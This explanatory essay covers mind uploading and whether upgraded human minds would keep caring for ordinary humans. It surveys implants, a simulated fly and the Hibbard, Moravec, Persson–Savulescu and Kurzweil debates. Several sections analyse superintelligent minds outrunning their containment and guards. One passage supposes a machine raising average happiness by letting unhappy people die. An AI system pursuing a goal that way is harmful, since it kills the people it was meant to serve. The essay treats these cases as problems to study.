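# Would humans choose to become super-intelligent machines, and would upgraded minds keep caring for other humans?

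## The ways a human mind might move into a machine

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer or copying of a human mind into a computer. It is one of several proposals for extending human minds with machinery, and their supporters mostly hope to live longer, become more intelligent, or both. Nobody has uploaded a human mind, but some of the component technologies exist in early form, and several companies and laboratories are working on them.

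In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard predicted that most people would want to become super-intelligent machines, and warned that humans would be dangerous with such power because they do not love all other humans. These claims raise three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether people would choose the change. The second is whether they would survive it, or whether the machine would hold somebody new with their memories. The third is whether an upgraded mind (a human mind made far more intelligent by adding machine parts or by moving into a machine) would still care about ordinary humans, the people who keep an unaltered biological brain.

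Whether people would choose to move into a machine, whether they would survive the move, and whether the resulting mind would care about others are separate questions. A person might eagerly choose a procedure that kills her because she wrongly believes she will survive it. Survival also doesn't determine whether the mind keeps caring, since a copy that is a new person might still be kind to everyone the original loved, and a person who survives might stop caring.

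### Three routes

The least drastic route is to keep the brain and add to it with a brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals between a living brain and a computer. Surgeons put electrodes in or on the brain, the electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons, and software turns the pattern into a cursor movement or a word. The computer can also send signals to the brain, which is how an implant for blind people would work. The brain still does nearly all of the thinking. A person would become an upgraded mind only if the machine came to do much of the thinking, and there is no obvious point at which that would happen.

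Gradual replacement goes further, with small artificial parts taking over from small parts of a living brain, one after another, until none of the original is left. In the usual account, each artificial neuron receives the signals the old cell received and sends the signals it would have sent, so the rest of the brain carries on as before. The brain keeps working and the person stays awake throughout. No laboratory has done this to a whole brain. It would take artificial parts that match living neurons in every way that matters, including the slow changes by which neurons learn.

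Scan-and-copy means recording a brain's structure and building a working copy somewhere else. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes what this would involve for a fly. Researchers would anaesthetise the fly, embed it in resin and slice its brain into thousands of thin sections, destroying the original brain in the process. They would then image the sections and reconstruct the wiring, but they would also need measurements from thousands of other flies to fill in what the images cannot show.

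If a scanner could record a brain without damaging it, the patient would walk out of the clinic unchanged, and a computer would hold a second mind with the same memories up to the moment of the scan. It is hard to say that anything has moved into the machine in that case.

Advocates of uploading hope to build a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that an emulation must produce this behaviour by recreating the brain's internal workings at some level of detail, and that for uploading, matching internal states may matter more than matching outward behaviour. Neuroscientists do not yet know how much detail is needed.

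### Being the same and being alike

Numerical identity means being one and the same thing, rather than exactly alike. The everyday word "identical" covers both senses. Two mugs from one factory batch may be exactly alike, but an owner who breaks one has lost that mug, even though the other survives. A perfect scan-and-copy guarantees likeness at the moment of the scan, but people who fear the procedure doubt that it guarantees anything more.

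Psychological continuity is a different relation, made up of overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person at one time to a person at another. ChinaTechNews' *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) points out that people forget most of what they live through and are still themselves at 30, 50 and 70. A woman of 70 may remember nothing of her first school, but she remembers being 50, and at 50 she remembered being 30. Some philosophers think this chain makes her the same person throughout her life. If they are right, an upload that continues the chain has at least a claim to be her.

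Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together, not on what they are made of. A laptop has different chips from a Nintendo 64, an old games console, but it can run the console's games because a program reproduces the logic of the console's processor, memory and graphics. For much the same reason, a functionalist expects a faithful enough emulation of a brain to think and feel. Someone who thinks experience requires living tissue expects the emulation only to behave as though it thinks and feels, so watching its behaviour would not settle the disagreement.

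Functionalism also does not settle whether a person would survive the move into a machine. Two laptops can run the same game at once, and similarly, a person can accept that the machine thinks and feels exactly as she does and still insist that it is somebody else. The word "upload" tends to hide this problem. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that when someone uploads a photo, the file on the computer *is* the photo. This way of talking works for photos because hardly anyone minds which copy they have, but people do mind which copy of themselves goes on living.

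### What implants can do in late 2026

Only the first of the three routes has human users. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June. A man with ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling the muscles, used a speech implant every day for two years without researchers on hand. The implant turns his attempts to speak into a synthesised voice, and it produced his words with 99% accuracy. The man, Casey Harrell, can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026).

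Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, published figures from its own speech trial on 28 October 2026. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that one participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and about one word in seventeen wrong. The company plans to enrol about six people, mainly to measure safety over the first twelve months and secondarily to measure speech performance. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* also lists work on helping people with quadriplegia control a computer and a robotic arm, and an upcoming trial of artificial vision.

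These are large gains, but they all restore abilities that people had lost. None of the trials aims to make a healthy person more intelligent, although Neuralink and a younger company, Merge Labs, both have ambitions of that kind.

### The simulated fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fruit fly wandering around a sandpit beside an image of its brain. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal". He wrote that the company's goal is an uploaded human who is free from illness and death, can run faster than real time, and keeps the original's values and relationships. Such an upload, he wrote, "should feel like you", but a copy could resemble the original that closely without being the same person.

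Two days later, Eon Systems published a much more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The system's brain is a 2024 model with about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million connections. Its wiring follows a connectome, a map of the neurons in an adult fly's brain and the connections between them. Each model neuron is very simple. It adds up its incoming signals, the total decays over time, and the neuron fires if the total passes a threshold. The system's body is a published physics simulation of a fly with 87 joints.

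Eon joined the two in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

- Contact with virtual sugar or virtual dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
- Activity spreads through the network.
- Software reads a handful of "descending" neurons, the kind that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and converts their activity into instructions such as turn, go forward, groom or feed.
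- The body moves, which changes what the senses pick up next.

The fly on screen follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean itself when dust builds up, and eats.

Much of what looks impressive in the video comes from the body. Controllers that programmers had already trained to imitate walking flies produce the leg movements, and the brain model supplies little more than speed and direction. Eon's engineers chose by hand how brain signals map onto movements. The demonstration uses only a few descending neurons, while a living fly has more than a thousand. The company calls the visual activity "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. Andregg also said the fly had "91% behavior accuracy", but Eon's technical account doesn't include that figure or any test that would produce it.

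Hunger, arousal, hormones and learning are largely missing too. The simulated fly cannot form long-term memories, as Andregg acknowledged, because the simple neuron model has no rule for changing connections with experience. A human emulation with the same gap could not form long-term memories after it was switched on, so its new experiences would not join the chain of memory that psychological continuity requires.

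*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* expresses doubt that the video could show a faithful brain at work, even in principle. A three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same footage. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *The digital sphinx*. They used random connections to feed signals from a simulated fly body into the connectome of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs. They then trained a separate artificial network, by rewarded trial and error, to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's six legs. The simulated body walked convincingly like a fly, but only the translating network had been trained, and a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's connectome.

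The experiment shows that a lifelike walk is very weak evidence that a brain model is faithful. It does not prove that Eon's brain model contributes nothing, because Eon's hand-set interface differs from the experiment's trained translator. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the 2024 brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, partly agrees. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he says that the fly is not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

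The Carboncopies Foundation proposes a stricter test, in which an upload must hold the specific memories or connection strengths of one individual. Otherwise, it is a generic model of the species. The same test applies directly to people.

Such a copy would also require a map of a whole human brain, which nobody has made. The largest brain map made by September 2026 covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). A human brain has billions of neurons and trillions of connections.

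### Stanford's digital twin

On 2 November 2026 Stanford University launched a project to record about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The project is less like uploading than it sounds, and the article reports open questions about how useful and feasible it is. Private donors are funding it, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

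The team will use two kinds of scanner because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A very strong MRI machine locates brain activity well but times it poorly, while a wearable helmet that senses the brain's magnetic fields times activity to the millisecond but locates it only roughly (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*). In mid-November the researchers were still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

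Here, a "digital twin" is only a model that predicts how a brain, or part of one, responds. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes an earlier twin, built by Stanford researchers, that covered only the mouse visual cortex. The researchers recorded neurons while mice watched action films, trained a model on the recordings, and could then predict how the neurons would respond to new images. The human project has the same aim on a larger scale. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes one predictive model trained across many participants, for use in research and eventually in treating brain disorders. The MRI scanner resolves detail at about a millimetre, which is far too coarse to pick out single neurons or the connections between them. A model like this might predict how a typical brain responds to a scene or a drug, but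 it would not contain any participant's childhood memories.

### What neuroscientists expect

Whether a brain's structure holds enough information to rebuild a mind is partly a question about memory. In *What are memories made of?* (*PLOS One*), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists on this question. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 came from the lists of a computational neuroscience conference.

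The question closest to uploading asked participants to imagine a detailed static map of "an individual animal's brain", such as an ideal preservation procedure might yield, along with recordings of brain activity from other members of the species but none from that individual. They then estimated the probability that "a whole brain emulation could in theory be created", meaning one that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain". The median estimate was 40%, and 62% when the scenario included recordings from the same animal's own brain cells.

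The median estimate was 41% for a weaker claim, that a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers clustered near 10% and near 75%, so the median is a little misleading, and neuroscientists seem more divided than lukewarm. The memory specialists were more doubtful, with a median of 30% against 50% for the conference group, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be chance.

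Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked participants when they expected emulations to arrive. The median participant gave even odds of an emulated nematode worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, with a 10% chance of an emulated human by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200.

These dates are rough. Participants chose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, so the human estimate is coarse. Only 12.1% of the invited specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded. About a quarter of those who started did not finish, and people who find the topic silly may have been among those who dropped out. The survey also ran from August to October 2024, before any of the 2026 work described above.

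The survey required an emulation to behave in a way that nobody could tell apart from the original, and it told participants to leave moral and philosophical consequences aside. A neuroscientist could therefore answer 90% and still believe that the person being emulated would die during the procedure.

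## The view that people will want it but must first be made to care for everyone

Bill Hibbard did not wait for neuroscientists to agree about emulation. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, took it for granted that human minds would one day move into machines, probably with the help of the nanobots (microscopic robots) that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had described to a conference the year before. He wanted to know what would then happen to everybody else. His argument has six steps:

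1. Moving into a machine would offer an indefinite lifespan and much greater intelligence, and most people would eventually want both.
2. Society will not forbid something that most people want.
3. Humans are selfish and do not love all other humans, and they would take these feelings with them.
4. Human intelligence would come to vary far more than it does now.
5. People who stayed in their own brains would therefore be "totally at the mercy" of those who had left.
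6. So society should allow the move only into machines that make the mind love everyone.

The evidence that people will want to upgrade is mostly analogy. Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, points out that people already exercise, pay for medical care, read, solve puzzles and save for retirement, and he treats upgrading as an extension of these habits. But none of these habits puts a person's survival in doubt, so the analogy works better for implants than for scanning and copying a brain. A woman who would happily take a pill to live to 150 might still refuse to let a laboratory slice up her brain to scan it.

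The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose plan for such people Hibbard rejected, made a slightly weaker prediction. In *Robot* (1999), he expected many of our descendants to upload themselves in a bid for immortality. "Many" might be a minority, which a majority can outvote, so the second step would need some other support.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. If he was right, a ban could fail even in a country where most people supported it.

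### How wide the gap would be

Hibbard supported the fourth step by comparing the ranges of human intelligence and computer power. The highest IQ in history is about 200, only twice the average, while the largest computer of 2001 may have had 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of the average one. He concluded that once minds ran on computers, the gaps between people would grow enormously, reversing a long trend towards social equality.

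The figures do not measure comparable things. Modern IQ testers set the average score at 100 and score everyone else by how far their performance is from the average, relative to the spread in the population. A score of 200 means that almost nobody does as well, not that the person is twice as intelligent as average. If testers had set the average at 1,000 and kept the same spread, someone who now scores 200 would score 1,100 and look only 10% cleverer than average.

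Computing power is not the same as intelligence, although it is a real quantity and one machine can have 10,000 times as much of it as another. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not, unless someone also rewired the dog's mind. A person who bought 10,000 times the hardware might likewise get 10,000 times the speed, or many copies of herself, without any deeper understanding.

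By 2008 Hibbard had his own doubts about IQ. He wrote that it is hard to understand what a machine IQ of a million would mean, and suggested instead counting the people a mind can know well. Humans can know about 200, and he expected large machines to know billions. A mind that knew two billion people well would know ten million times as many as a human does, and that ratio is meaningful because it compares simple counts. This is a narrow measure of intelligence, but it bears directly on power, because such a mind could predict how individual people would vote, spend and bargain, while politicians today have to rely on statistics about groups.

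Hibbard's 2008 argument about money is also better than the comparison with computers. The richest people have nearly a million times the average person's wealth, but they cannot buy even a slightly larger brain. If they could buy intelligence, use it to get richer and never die, Hibbard thought they would end up owning and ruling the world. His argument requires only that extra money buys some extra useful intelligence, at whatever rate.

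Hibbard expected ordinary humans to lose their say in politics first. Adults do not consult young children about economic policy, because the children could not follow the discussion. Upgraded minds with ordinary human motives would treat ordinary adults similarly. Many countries have a separate legal system for children, and animals have a very different legal status from humans. He thought large differences in intelligence among adults would certainly lead to different rights too.

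One part of Hibbard's own programme weakens the claim that ordinary humans would be *totally* at anyone's mercy. Most of the 2001 article concerns artificial minds, and he wanted regulators to require that these love all humans unconditionally. If such machines existed before the first upgraded minds, they could protect people who had not upgraded, but only while the machines remained at least as capable as the upgraded minds.

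### Evolved motives in a stronger mind

Vinge had hoped that "intelligence amplification", his term for making people cleverer with computers and networks, would be a safer path. He expected it to be easier than building an artificial mind, and it would let humans take part in whatever came next. A reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", and Vinge agreed. He thought that millions of years of evolution had taught humans to treat competition as deadly, even though the losers today can often copy the winners or join them. He wrote that a mind built from nothing might be kinder than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon".

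Hibbard gave a similar explanation of the danger. He thought humans had probably inherited their xenophobia from the same ancestors as chimpanzees did, and that descendants of the gentler pygmy chimpanzees might have been more loving. This is speculative, but the argument only requires that some of the people who upgrade will be selfish.

Vinge's contrast between an upgraded human and a mind built from scratch is weaker. In 2008 Hibbard observed that human motives mix self-interest with compassion, whereas a corporation could build a mind that values only profit. Such a mind would have inherited no aggression from evolution, but it would have no sympathy either. Starting from scratch helps only if the builders choose good values, while an upgraded human at least starts with some concern for other people. Vinge's warning still counts against the idea that amplifying a person is safe because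 that person is human.

### Moravec's Exes

If people cannot be stopped from upgrading, perhaps they can be made to leave Earth. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) coined "Ex" for the ex-humans and robot companies that would live in space, beyond the reach of Earth's laws. He expected that if governments outlawed the change, some people would make it secretly, leading to "very ugly confrontations" when others found out. But if governments allowed it freely, he thought transformed humans "might routinely trample the planet".

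Moravec's compromise was to let people on Earth improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up legal standing as a human, losing the vote, a guaranteed income, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In exchange, they would receive enough money to set up a comfortable home in space and complete freedom there. Moravec suggested that voters might let a person leave one copy behind, psychologically altered to prefer staying.

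Hibbard dismissed the plan because it depends on keeping the Exes away from Earth, which "will ultimately be impossible". He did not explain why, but his 2008 paper quotes Kurzweil's view that a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. Moravec had a partial answer, because superintelligent robot companies, rather than ordinary humans, would guard Earth, and their basic laws would include police duties.

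However, Moravec also expected minds in space to develop faster than anything in Earth's "tame economy", so the guards would fall further behind every year. He seems to have accepted that exile would therefore protect Earth only for a time. *Re: Disquieting transhumanism* (Fehlinger, 2001), a post to a mailing list, quotes the relevant lines of Moravec's 1999 book, including "The genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever."

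Moravec was more hopeful. He thought ex-humans would probably stay decent ("why choose to become a psychopath?"), partly because a good reputation is valuable to someone who lives for ever among minds that can remember billions of others. But reputation mostly gives an Ex a reason to treat potential trading partners well, and ordinary humans would have little to trade. Moravec also expected Exes to absorb any neighbour that failed to keep up, and wrote that this "may be routine" for humans who left Earth too late.

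### The bargain

Hibbard wanted to change what upgraded minds care about, so that nobody would have to contain them. In the 2008 version of his bargain, a mind may have much greater than normal human intelligence only if it values the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. He chose life satisfaction over pleasure so that upgraded minds would not drug people into bliss, and he wanted people to judge their own satisfaction.

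The method relies on Hibbard's view that human brains learn largely by reinforcement. A mind that learns this way has built-in rewards and punishments, and it learns whatever behaviour brings more reward. If engineers replaced the rewards, the behaviour would gradually change to match. A man who had enjoyed humiliating a rival would, after the upgrade, feel bad whenever the rival was miserable, and he would eventually stop.

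Under this view, unhappiness should also count for more than happiness, so that upgraded minds focus on the people who most need help, as parents do with a struggling child. An upgraded mind should add computing power only when it predicts that doing so will make others happier overall. This condition is meant to keep it from taking resources that other people need.

Hibbard wrote that people will accept these terms "if they understand the consequences of not doing so". But in his second step he thought a ban would fail because people want long life and intelligence too much, and the same desire might defeat the condition. A selfish person has good reason to vote for a rule that makes everyone else's upgrade loving, and then look for a clinic that will ignore the rule for him.

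The condition is still more likely to work than a ban, since people who obey it get nearly everything they wanted, so fewer would go to an illegal clinic. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, also proposed international treaties and public research money to keep regulated projects ahead of illegal ones, and expected regulated machines to be good at detecting the illegal ones. These measures would probably catch most cheats, but by his own account of the gap, one who got far enough ahead could cause a disaster.

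Somebody also has to decide what counts as caring for everyone. Sparrow argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* that calling a change to someone's emotions a "moral" improvement assumes a particular and contested account of what it is to act morally. Hibbard thought democratic politics would have to settle such questions. Voters would then choose the motives of minds that might outlive them by thousands of years.

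### Counting the dead

A powerful mind that cares about the wrong measure of human happiness could be worse than one that does not care. In 2001 Hibbard warned that a machine told to maximise average human happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. He later proposed that the machine keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible level of happiness.

Suppose five people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and four score 8 while the fifth scores 2.

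| Situation | Total | People counted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five alive | 34 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Unhappy person dies, and the dead do not count | 32 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Unhappy person dies, and the dead count as 0 | 32 | 5 | 6.4 |

A mind that ignores the dead can raise average happiness from 6.8 to 8 by letting the fifth person die, without making anyone happier. Under Hibbard's rule, her death lowers the average to 6.4, so the mind has a reason to keep her alive and a stronger reason to help her.

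The rule is not enough by itself. Suppose her death frees money and attention that raise the other four from 8 to 8.6. The average is then 6.88 even with her counted as 0, which is slightly higher than before. Hibbard's extra weight for unhappiness can reverse this result. If each score counts by its square root, for example, the total is about 12.7 with everyone alive and 11.7 after her death. But if fourteen people instead of four each gained 0.6 from her death, the total would be higher with her dead. The minds Hibbard envisioned would add up the happiness of billions, so even much smaller gains per person could outweigh a death.

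In 2005 Hibbard preferred a stricter principle, borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, that machines should try to maximise the happiness of the least happy people. This does protect the fifth person, however many others would gain from her death, because her death would reduce the lowest score from 2 to 0. But it clashes with the rule on the dead, because once anyone has died, the lowest score stays at 0 whatever the machine does, and the principle no longer favours any action over another. A tie-break that moves on to the next-worst-off person whenever the lowest scores are equal would fix this. Hibbard noticed a milder form of the problem, in which inconsolably unhappy people take up so much of a machine's effort that it neglects everyone else.

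Requiring upgraded minds to care for everyone would not settle what to do about a patient in permanent agony who asks to die. If death always gets the worst possible score, the upgraded mind must always refuse her. Hibbard listed euthanasia among the questions that would have to be decided politically.

### Whether the loving mind is still the same person

In 2001 Hibbard conceded that human minds moved into machines "will not be themselves" unless they bring along all their selfish and negative emotions. He thought constant reinforcement in the new machine would then make them unlearn those emotions.

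Hibbard gave a fuller answer in his 2005 essay, where he wrote that an upload with altered values would be the "same person" (his quotation marks) because it would start with all the habits of the original human. The new values would change its behaviour only as it learned. He added that uploads will have to learn a great deal anyway, since they may have more than two eyes or hands.

This mostly preserves psychological continuity, because each day the upload remembers the day before and has changed only a little. But the changes add up. Hibbard's slides for a talk, *Public Policy About Mind Migration*, describe the result as a "permanent conversion to only positive moments". After the conversion, a fiercely ambitious man, jealous in love, who had not forgiven his brother in thirty years would remember the quarrel perfectly but feel only goodwill. The change in his character would count against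 the claim that he is the same man, even though his memories would support it.

Many people mellow between 20 and 70, and their families still see them as the same people, which supports Hibbard's view. But they mellow partly through their own experience and judgement, and they can harden again. Hibbard described the pressure on an upload as "constant and irresistible", so the upload's own experience and judgement would play no part in the change, and it could not harden again.

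A slow conversion would also leave the machine with a superintelligent mind that still has many of its old selfish habits, which is the danger the bargain was supposed to remove, while a fast one would make the claim that the same person has survived much weaker. Running the upload at ordinary human ability until its habits had changed, and only then making it more intelligent, would deal with the danger. But it would not help someone who concludes that the gentler mind at the end of the process isn't him. He would have no selfish reason to accept the bargain, and Hibbard was relying on people's selfish wish to go on living to get them to accept it.

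### Persson and Savulescu against Harris

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu reached a similar conclusion about much nearer-term technology. They worried about cognitive enhancement, which uses drugs, implants or genetic changes to improve people's thinking. They argued that it must be accompanied by moral enhancement, which uses biological or technical means to make people behave better towards others.

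The bioethicist John Harris disagreed with Persson and Savulescu, whose argument he quotes as five claims in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). First, it is much easier to cause great harm than to do equal good. Second, scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, puts mass killing within reach of small groups or even individuals. Third, a huge population is bound to include a few people who want to do this, unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced. Fourth, moral enhancement on that scale is unlikely to be possible soon. Fifth, until it is possible, faster progress is therefore in one respect a change for the worse. Persson and Savulescu added that safe and effective moral enhancement, if anyone develops it, should be compulsory.

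Persson and Savulescu ask for more than Hibbard did. Hibbard feared the people who upgrade, so his condition applies only to them. Persson and Savulescu would require everyone to take the treatment, because they feared the rare person who would release a plague, and nobody can tell in advance who that is.

Harris called the first claim, that it is easier to harm people than to help them, absurd. His counterexample was a 2009 flight on which a passenger and the cabin crew overpowered a man trying to blow up the plane, probably saving all 290 people on board within minutes. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply that such chances are extremely rare, while almost any driver could plough into a crowd on any day. They also compare a human life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards in place to stand but falls when a single one is removed. Their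 reply seems right, and it matters for upgraded minds because a few that care about nobody could do damage that a much larger number of kind ones could not undo.

Harris's main objection concerns freedom. He argued that good behaviour has moral worth only if the person could have behaved badly, drawing on a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost* in which God says that he made humans able to stand, "though free to fall".

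Persson and Savulescu answer that a treatment that makes people choose well more often would leave them free on either view of freedom. If freedom is compatible with our choices being fully determined by earlier causes, the treatment takes none away, because earlier causes determined people's choices before it too. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines our choices, no treatment can guarantee good behaviour, and people remain free to act badly. They add that we don't regard thoroughly decent people as robots, even though such people already find some acts unthinkable.

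The last point is a good one, but the dilemma leaves out who does the determining. A woman who became kind through her own reflection and a woman whose government made her kind by compulsory treatment may behave identically, yet many people would still say the government wronged the second woman. Hibbard's bargain is easier to defend on this count because people could turn it down and keep the life they have. It is harder to defend on another count because Hibbard wanted a pressure that nobody could resist, whereas *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* argues from existing evidence that treatments would probably shift only some moral tendencies, so people could still choose to act badly.

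An alternative would be to leave people's motives alone and block only their worst actions. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend a thought experiment they call the God Machine, a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents those that would lead to atrocities. They say it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the freedom it takes away. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that restricting actions might not count as moral enhancement, because people could keep all their immoral motives. For an upgraded mind, this would at least avoid Hibbard's identity problem, since the jealous brother would stay jealous. But the machine would have to predict a mind that might be cleverer than itself, so it would run into the same difficulty as Moravec's guards.

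Harris also doubted that anyone could remove bad emotions without damaging good ones. A strong aversion to a racial group is bad, but a strong aversion to someone who tortured your family seems to be part of having a moral outlook. He thought interventions against racism might also weaken family ties. This objection is stronger against Hibbard, who wanted to remove negative emotions in general. An upgraded mother who valued everyone's satisfaction, with extra weight for the unhappiest, might attend to a miserable stranger before her own fairly happy son. Hibbard would probably count that as a success, even if her son disagreed.

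Harris also objects to making cognitive enhancement wait for moral enhancement, which may be a very long way off. Diseases kill people every day, and cognitive enhancement could speed up the search for cures. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that holding back cognitive enhancement would also hold back the research that moral enhancement needs. Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever recommended waiting and ask why scientists cannot pursue both at once.

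That is a reasonable reply for drugs and implants. It is weaker for uploading, because Hibbard's bargain requires both changes to be ready at the same time. If engineers learn to move minds into machines before they learn to change what those minds value, the bargain amounts to a ban on uploading until they solve the second problem. People would grow old and die while they waited, and Hibbard had already argued that a ban on something so many people want would not hold.

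## The view that joining with machines is the best course for humans

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor from whom Hibbard borrowed the idea of nanobots, thinks people have already begun to join with machines and that going further will make them healthier and more capable. He sets no condition like Hibbard's. Other supporters, several of whom build AI for a living, also see joining as a defense, because they expect AI to displace humans who stay as they are.

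### From the phone to the bloodstream

Kurzweil starts with tools people already use. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he called them "brain extenders", because a child with a smartphone can reach most of human knowledge in a few keystrokes. The child still has to carry the phone, type a question and wait, which Kurzweil treats as inconveniences that engineers will remove.

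He expects that in the 2030s people will put computers the size of blood cells into their bloodstream. These nanobots would travel to the brain and link it to computers in the cloud, which would extend the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles language and planning. A person trying to recall a name would then get it immediately. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) quotes his prediction that people will not know whether a thought "came from our biological intelligence or our computational intelligence".

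Moravec imagined surgery that replaces the brain with machinery bit by bit. Kurzweil would leave the brain in place and add so much machinery to it that the machinery does most of the thinking. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he said that the non-biological portion of human intelligence "will predominate".

He gave his current dates in a March 2025 talk, which *Ray Kurzweil* transcribes:

- By 2029, AI matches human intelligence. He means the best human at each task, not a typical one.
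- Around 2032, medical progress starts to add a year of life expectancy for every year that a careful person lives.
- In the 2030s, people connect their brains to the cloud.
- In 2045 comes the "singularity", when people expand their intelligence a millionfold.

In September 2026 he still held to 2029 and 2045, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

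Kurzweil first published the 2029 date in 1999. By his account, most of the experts at a Stanford conference the following year thought machines would need another century. His date no longer looks outlandish, which is a good reason to take him seriously about AI but a weaker reason to trust him about nanobots. He relies on the falling price of computation, but cheaper computation does not solve the problems of getting a device into brain tissue safely and working out which neurons it should signal. Kurzweil expects AI to speed up biology as well, by testing billions of molecules in simulation. That might greatly shorten the design work, but someone would still have to monitor the first patients for years.

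The millionfold figure seems to come from the same price trend. Kurzweil says that the price of information technology halves every year, and twenty halvings cut a price by a factor of about a million. The same sum spent on cloud computing would therefore buy about a million times as much computing power in 2045 as in 2025. But more computing power need not bring more understanding, as Vinge's example of a dog's mind running at high speed illustrates.

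The argument from tools shows that the skull is not an important boundary in itself. If a forgetful man may keep a notebook in his pocket, it is hard to see why he may not keep a memory aid in his head. But the argument doesn't show that joining with machines completely would be good, since a series of small, sensible steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would have chosen at the start.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also thinks humans have begun joining with machines, but he describes the phone much less cheerfully. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he wrote that phones tell people what to do and social media feeds "determine how we feel". He admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms steered him toward.

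### Bostrom's case for growing up further

While Kurzweil mostly makes predictions, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) asked in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* whether becoming posthuman would be good for the people who did it. He defined a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond anything a current human could reach without new technology. He considered the capacities to stay healthy, to think, and to feel, the last of which includes responding well to other people. Upgraded minds count as posthuman under this definition, but so does someone of ordinary intelligence who is still vigorous at 170.

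Bostrom argued that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He did not claim that every posthuman life would be good, and he set aside the costs, the medical risks and the effects on society.

He pointed out that people already value these capacities. They buy cars with airbags, pay for schools, drink coffee to stay alert and try to control their tempers. If a little more health or understanding is good, he saw no reason why the benefit should stop exactly at the limit of what humans can now achieve.

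One objection is that many people say they don't want very long lives. In a survey Bostrom cites, only 27% of respondents wanted to reach 100, given what they expected old age to be like. That figure is poor evidence that people would refuse extra healthy years, because 64% of the same respondents said it would be worth giving up alcohol, watching their diet and avoiding stress if they could live to 100 or older. Bostrom suspects the second question felt more like a real choice. A simpler explanation is that people pictured decline when they answered the first question and a healthy old age when they answered the second.

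For intelligence, Bostrom relied instead on the observation that musically gifted people seem keener to improve their playing than people with no ear for music, which suggests that the desire for ability does not fade as ability grows. He says this evidence is anecdotal and concedes that gifted people may have become good because they were already keen. Even if the pattern is real, it covers only the human range, so it does not show that a violinist who wants to play better would also want a mind that finds violin music trivial.

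Bostrom argues that an upgraded mind could still enjoy simple things, as a lover of difficult modern music can enjoy a folk song, and could also create art that humans cannot imagine. He compares humans to a tribe that has never left its narrow valley. The land beyond is so large that it probably contains something valuable, even if nobody can say what.

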